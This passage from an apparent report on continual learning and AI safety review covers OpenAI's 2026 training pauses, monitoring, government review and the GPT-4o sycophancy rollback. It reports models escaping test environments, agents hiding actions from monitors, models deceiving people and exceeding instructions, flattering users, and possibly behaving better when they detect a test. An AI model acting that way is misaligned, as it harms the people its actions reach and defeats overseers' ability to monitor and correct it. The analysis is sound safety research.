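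A night's training in the shopping experiments took only one to four minutes, so the model could have updated itself much more often. That would probably have made the collapse happen sooner when the judge was poor. With a perfect judge, the model might have levelled off in less than a week, but at the same score.

### Too few rounds to show compounding

Most of these studies are too short to distinguish compounding from steady progress. If one model gains 5% of its current score each round and another gains 5% of its original score each round, their scores diverge slowly, as the next table shows.

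| Rounds | Compounding | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.103 times | 1.100 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times | 1.25 times |
| 20 | 2.65 times | 2.00 times |

After two rounds the difference is about 0.2%, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.5% between repeated runs in Li and colleagues' scores. Corrêa and colleagues' gains are large enough to show a downward trend after five rounds. Only Kongsilp's experiments have enough rounds to reveal slow compounding, and in those the score stayed flat or fell.

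These results may not apply to the largest commercial models. Kongsilp leaves open the possibility that larger models judge their own work more reliably, but Fallah and colleagues cite research in which larger language models forgot more. The experiments also use narrow sets of tasks, such as one shop or one kind of puzzle. A model given new and harder tasks as it improved would have more left to learn.

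### How much of the loop remains

Online updating mainly shortens training and the wait for a release date. In the earlier example of a 22-week loop, instant training left 14 weeks of other work and raised the yearly growth factor only from 3.3 to 4.0. If an automatic check like the one in CLaaS also removed the six weeks of feedback and labelling, eight weeks of evaluation, review, testing and rollout would remain, and the growth factor would rise to 4.8.

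These factors apply only if *a*, the rate at which experience turns into improvement, stays at 2. In the experiments with several measured rounds, the improvement usually shrank from one round to the next. If *a* fell to 1, even a loop with no delay would give growth of only 2.7 times a year, less than the original 22-week loop gives when *a* is 2.

The experiments also leave out most of the remaining eight weeks of work. CLaaS loads each update into the running agent without a safety review or A/B test. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a company with millions of users would have to decide which updates to review before release.

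### Predictions for 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would prove tractable. Douglas expected this in 2026. Whether it had happened by early December depends on how continual learning is defined.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts lasting changes to the information and tools around a model as continual learning, along with changes to its weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also includes learning outside the weights. By that standard, people were already using products that learned continually. ChatGPT kept notes about its users, and Cursor said it updated Composer's weights as often as every five hours.

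A stricter test would be whether a general-purpose model can keep gaining skills from use over many updates without losing old ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new numbered flagship model in November 2026, which suggests they still delivered their main improvements as separate versions. Version numbers are weak evidence, though, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o without renaming it. The companies may also have unpublished methods.

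The best published experiments show quick gains on narrow tasks with little forgetting, but over only a few rounds, so none meets the stricter test. Douglas's prediction has therefore partly come true, for individual products with frequent feedback, but no one has demonstrated continual learning across a general-purpose model's skills.

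## How long safety review takes and what it catches

The six weeks for evaluation and safety review in the earlier example of a 22-week loop were an assumption. Dates that OpenAI published in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how long such work took at one company.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

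Tests of the next flagship, Astra, soon gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

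| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July to August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | Notice on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models again |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
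| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 17 November | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |

The resumption on 1 October ended a pause of about six days that was separate from the summer slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the large run had resumed a month earlier. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the pause began on 25 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

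According to the release date in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after the August notice. OpenAI acknowledges that safety work delayed parts of the model's development and release, but does not say by how many days. The model's newest data dates from 6 August, the day before the notice, so almost all of the time between that data and the release was in the period of extra safety work. The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so that part of the delay affected later models.

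OpenAI spent much of the time building defences rather than testing the model. Its engineers moved research jobs one by one into environments that were better isolated from the internet. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* also reported. Later models can use the same environments, so the next delay could be shorter. But the second pause came only three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

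OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely during training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

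This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. In the 22-week example, if all eight weeks of training slowed in proportion, training would take 9.6 weeks and the loop would be 7% longer. The real effect should be smaller, because the overhead applies to running the model and not to changing its weights. A developer can also offset the overhead by buying more computers, but can't shorten a pause that way.

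A requirement to finish a review before training starts would add more delay, because the review could not overlap with the training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### One pause compared with a delay in every loop

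A one-time pause affects growth differently from a review of the same length in every loop. In the delay equation from earlier, with a = 2 and a 22-week delay, capability grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. If all learning stops for two weeks and then continues as before, capability reaches every later level two weeks late. At any date after the pause, it is about 4.5% lower than it would have been.

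Adding a two-week review to every retraining loop lowers the growth rate from 1.20 to 1.17. This leaves capability 3.5% lower after one year, 10% lower after three and 30% lower after ten. The single pause lowers capability more than the permanent review does for about the first year, and less after that.

OpenAI's pauses were narrower than assumed in this calculation, since smaller training runs and product work continued. Its new monitoring and documentation are more likely than the pauses to have a lasting effect, because they apply to every later model.

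### Thirty days for a government review

A company that slows down alone may fall behind competitors that do not. Anthropic once promised to stop training a powerful model if it could not control it, but dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The company argues in its revised policy that the world could be less safe if only careful developers paused. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's decision to cancel a model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A review that applies to every developer would address both concerns.

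Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In August, companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out, according to Axios. The 30-day figure is the maximum period of early access, not a measured review time.

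If each version had to wait the full 30 days after training, a developer could complete at most 12 rounds a year, even if everything else were instant. The next table adds the review time to loops of different lengths. In the last column, the review begins during training, so only the part that continues after training adds time.

| Loop without the review | Training time within it | Rounds a year without review | Review after training | Review during training |
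|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2 hours | 1,752 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 12.2 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 22 weeks | 8 weeks | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A 30-day review need not add any time for a flagship model with a long training run. It could also run alongside the developer's own evaluation. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and it released the model 27 days later.

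A month-long review would eliminate nearly all the rounds for products like Cursor's. Developers could still release a new version every five hours if reviews overlapped, but 144 versions would be under review at any time, and each lesson would still take a month to reach users. Growth would fall much less than the number of rounds. With a = 2, the review would cut yearly growth from 7.4 times to 5.7 times for the five-hour loop, and from 3.3 times to 3.1 times for the 22-week loop.

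One drawback of overlapping safety review with training is that reviewers have to test an unfinished model. From early August to mid-September 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers snapshots of its o1 models from different stages of training. A flaw that appears only in the final weeks of training would be missing from the earlier snapshots. OpenAI says some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra missed its last changes. A developer can reduce this problem by repeating at least the automatic tests on the final version.

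Governments can also act after a release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Unlike a review before release, a withdrawal stops feedback that is already coming in. For 19 days, or 23% of the time between Claude Fable 5 and its successor, customers could not use the model or report its mistakes.

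Lawfare also reports that OpenAI first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It describes the review system as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A limited release lets a developer collect some feedback during a review, but from fewer people.

### What OpenAI's reviews found

The clearest case of a review stopping a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Jackson, it did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to exceed its instructions to finish a task. A benchmark of useful work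 might not reveal either fault, since a model that exceeds its instructions may finish more tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, as the company's new model for the hardest projects. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra. That is much less than a full 22-week loop, perhaps because OpenAI was already working on the next version. Although GPT-6.1 Astra failed its review, OpenAI released two cheaper models in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which Keverenge mentions.

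Reviews of the systems around a model also found faults. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, according to Reuters, and the exercise exposed another in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Monitoring is a weak reason to let training continue if agents can avoid it. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the problems in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

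Reviews can take longer for stronger models because old tests stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts direct the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only after this further testing, 25 days after the first notice. Faster computers can run a test more quickly, but somebody still has to notice that the test is no longer informative and design another.

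A clean result also proves less than it seems to. OpenAI built tests in which a model facing a very hard task had the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did. If a model misbehaves with probability q in each test, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is

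(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn)

If a model fails at rate q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn = 3. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and a developer would need 300,000 clean tests to show with the same confidence that it was below one in 100,000. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model's safety. The change log now includes a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

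### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its review, then withdrew it within days. The model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains why nobody stopped the release.

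The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic.

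Four kinds of check could have caught the problem.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | People seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not made this research part of its release process. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. They chose to trust the metrics, which the company later called the wrong decision.

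A longer review with the same tests would probably have passed the model too. The A/B test depended on users' approval, which training had also partly rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. A check is most useful when it measures something that training did not reward. Meta's A/B test, for example, exposed V12's failure because it measured engagement, which was separate from the reward.

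OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the fault in the model's behavior was clear. That night the company changed the model's written instructions, which immediately reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI responded by making behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers. Waiting for staff and volunteers to form an opinion, and then acting on it, adds more time to the retraining loop than running another automatic test, which adds little.

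### A model that changes after its test

OpenAI released the same version of GPT-4o that it had tested. A model that learns continually changes after release, so the results of even a perfect test soon go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users for six months.

The assistant might become more dangerous without anyone intending it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it gradually learns how to exploit those flaws. Its refusals might also weaken. When it declines a request, some people reply that they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If 95 of every 100 people who object have a legitimate purpose, training on their satisfaction would teach the assistant to give in to objections in general, including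 those from the other five.

A model that learns from its conversations might learn to recognize safety tests, which often consist of formal and systematic questions, and be more careful in them than in ordinary use. Testing more often increases this risk if the model learns from the test conversations. A developer can partly avoid this by testing a copy with fixed weights and keeping the conversations out of the training data. That does not help if the model has already learned the difference from people who probe the public version.

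Continual updates also make it harder to investigate what went wrong after a model causes harm. With numbered versions, an investigator can test the version that caused the harm. If the weights change every few hours, the investigator can do this only if the developer kept the right checkpoint, and also needs a record of what the model learned before it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests requiring detailed logs of updates. It also suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, although nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

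### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same difficulty with software that improves after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer may ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

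Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in breast scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner, as long as each version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company also wanted the software to examine lungs, it would have to apply again.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom an employer hires. A provider must normally repeat the official assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

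Approving the plan in advance removes the slow review from each retraining cycle and leaves only the tests in the plan. This could make growth much faster. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, cutting the overhead from one month to one week raised yearly growth from 34% to 85%.

Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose language model. Software that reads scans has one purpose and a measurable error rate, while people use a chat model for purposes its developer never considered. A plan that allowed retraining on recent user feedback as long as the standard tests still looked good would have allowed GPT-4o's update. A workable plan would have to be narrower. It might allow updates to a model's coding style but require a new review if its hacking ability rose or its refusal rate fell.

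### How small changes add up

Even with suitable limits, a series of permitted changes can produce a model that nobody would have approved. Suppose an approved model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the rules allow each update to lower that rate by up to half a percentage point from the version before. With an update every five hours, the rate could fall by about 17 points in a week, to 82%, without any update breaking the rules.

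Ordinary testing would have trouble detecting the change from a single update, because with 1,000 test requests the margin of error on a 99% refusal rate is about 0.6 points, which is more than the permitted fall. A reward signal usually pushes every update in the same direction, as users' ratings probably did with GPT-4o, so the changes tend to add up. If the changes were random instead, they would largely cancel out, and a typical shift after 34 updates would be about three points.

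The remedy is to compare each new version with the approved one as well as its predecessor, and to limit how far it can drift from the approved one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls these limits drift bounds and suggests evaluating a model again whenever it exceeds them. If the limit were a total fall of two points, the model in this example would reach it after four updates, or 20 hours.

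Such limits cover only what the developer measures, and nobody was measuring sycophancy in April 2025. Examining the model's internal workings might help. If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check that those features were intact after each update, and perhaps catch damage before the model's behaviour visibly changed. The Oxford group acknowledges that methods for tracking such features through repeated training are not yet mature.

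### Automatic tests with full reviews at intervals

A developer could combine these ideas by running automatic tests on every checkpoint, as Cursor does, and saving the full review for when the model has moved a set distance from the approved version. Suppose the model takes 90 days to move that far, and updates stop during a 30-day review. Each year, the developer would complete about 1,300 five-hour rounds and three full reviews. If every version needed the 30-day review, it would complete only 12 rounds a year.

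Frequent releases require stricter automatic tests because a harmful version gets more chances to pass. If a bad checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tests one checkpoint a month will seldom release a bad one. But if a fault in the training signal makes all 34 checkpoints in a week bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁴, or 83%, assuming the results are independent. The developer could stop updating after several failures in a row, which would point to a fault in training and not just in one version.

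It makes sense to set the threshold for a full review by capability as well as by time. OpenAI's stricter treatment of Astra began when test results suggested a new level of hacking ability, not on a fixed date. An update that crosses such a level needs a full review even if it is small, while a large update to a model's tone may not need one. But the threshold must be set somewhat below the dangerous level, because otherwise a model could reach that level between two tests.

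### Staged release and rollback

Some faults are too rare for any practical test before release to find. Reliably detecting a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 conversations. A hundred testers who each hold 50 a day would need 60 days to reach that number. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, a release to 1% of users would reach it in about seven hours.

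In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small group, watches for problems and then expands access. This only works if somebody recognizes the problems, and OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update missed the one that mattered. Developers can also choose who gets access first and which abilities they can use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses received the model first so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a still smaller group of testers. The company could therefore begin to learn from ordinary use while delaying wider access to the riskiest abilities.

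If a fault gets through review, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day, but it had a recent version that it trusted. A developer that updates its model every five hours may not know which checkpoint was the last good one. Going back a week would also discard the useful things the model learned in 34 rounds of training. The faulty version's conversations would still be in the logs, and the next round of training could bring the fault back unless the developer removed them, much as old conversations preserved the emoji habit in Meta's models.

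Rolling back an update does not undo the harm the model has already done. An unsuitable tone may do little damage in three days, although the GPT-4o update could have encouraged some people to act on a harmful impulse. If a model has helped someone break into a hospital's computers, restoring last week's weights will not recover the stolen records. Developers can therefore keep the loop short for changes whose effects they can reverse, but they have to review abilities like Astra's before release.
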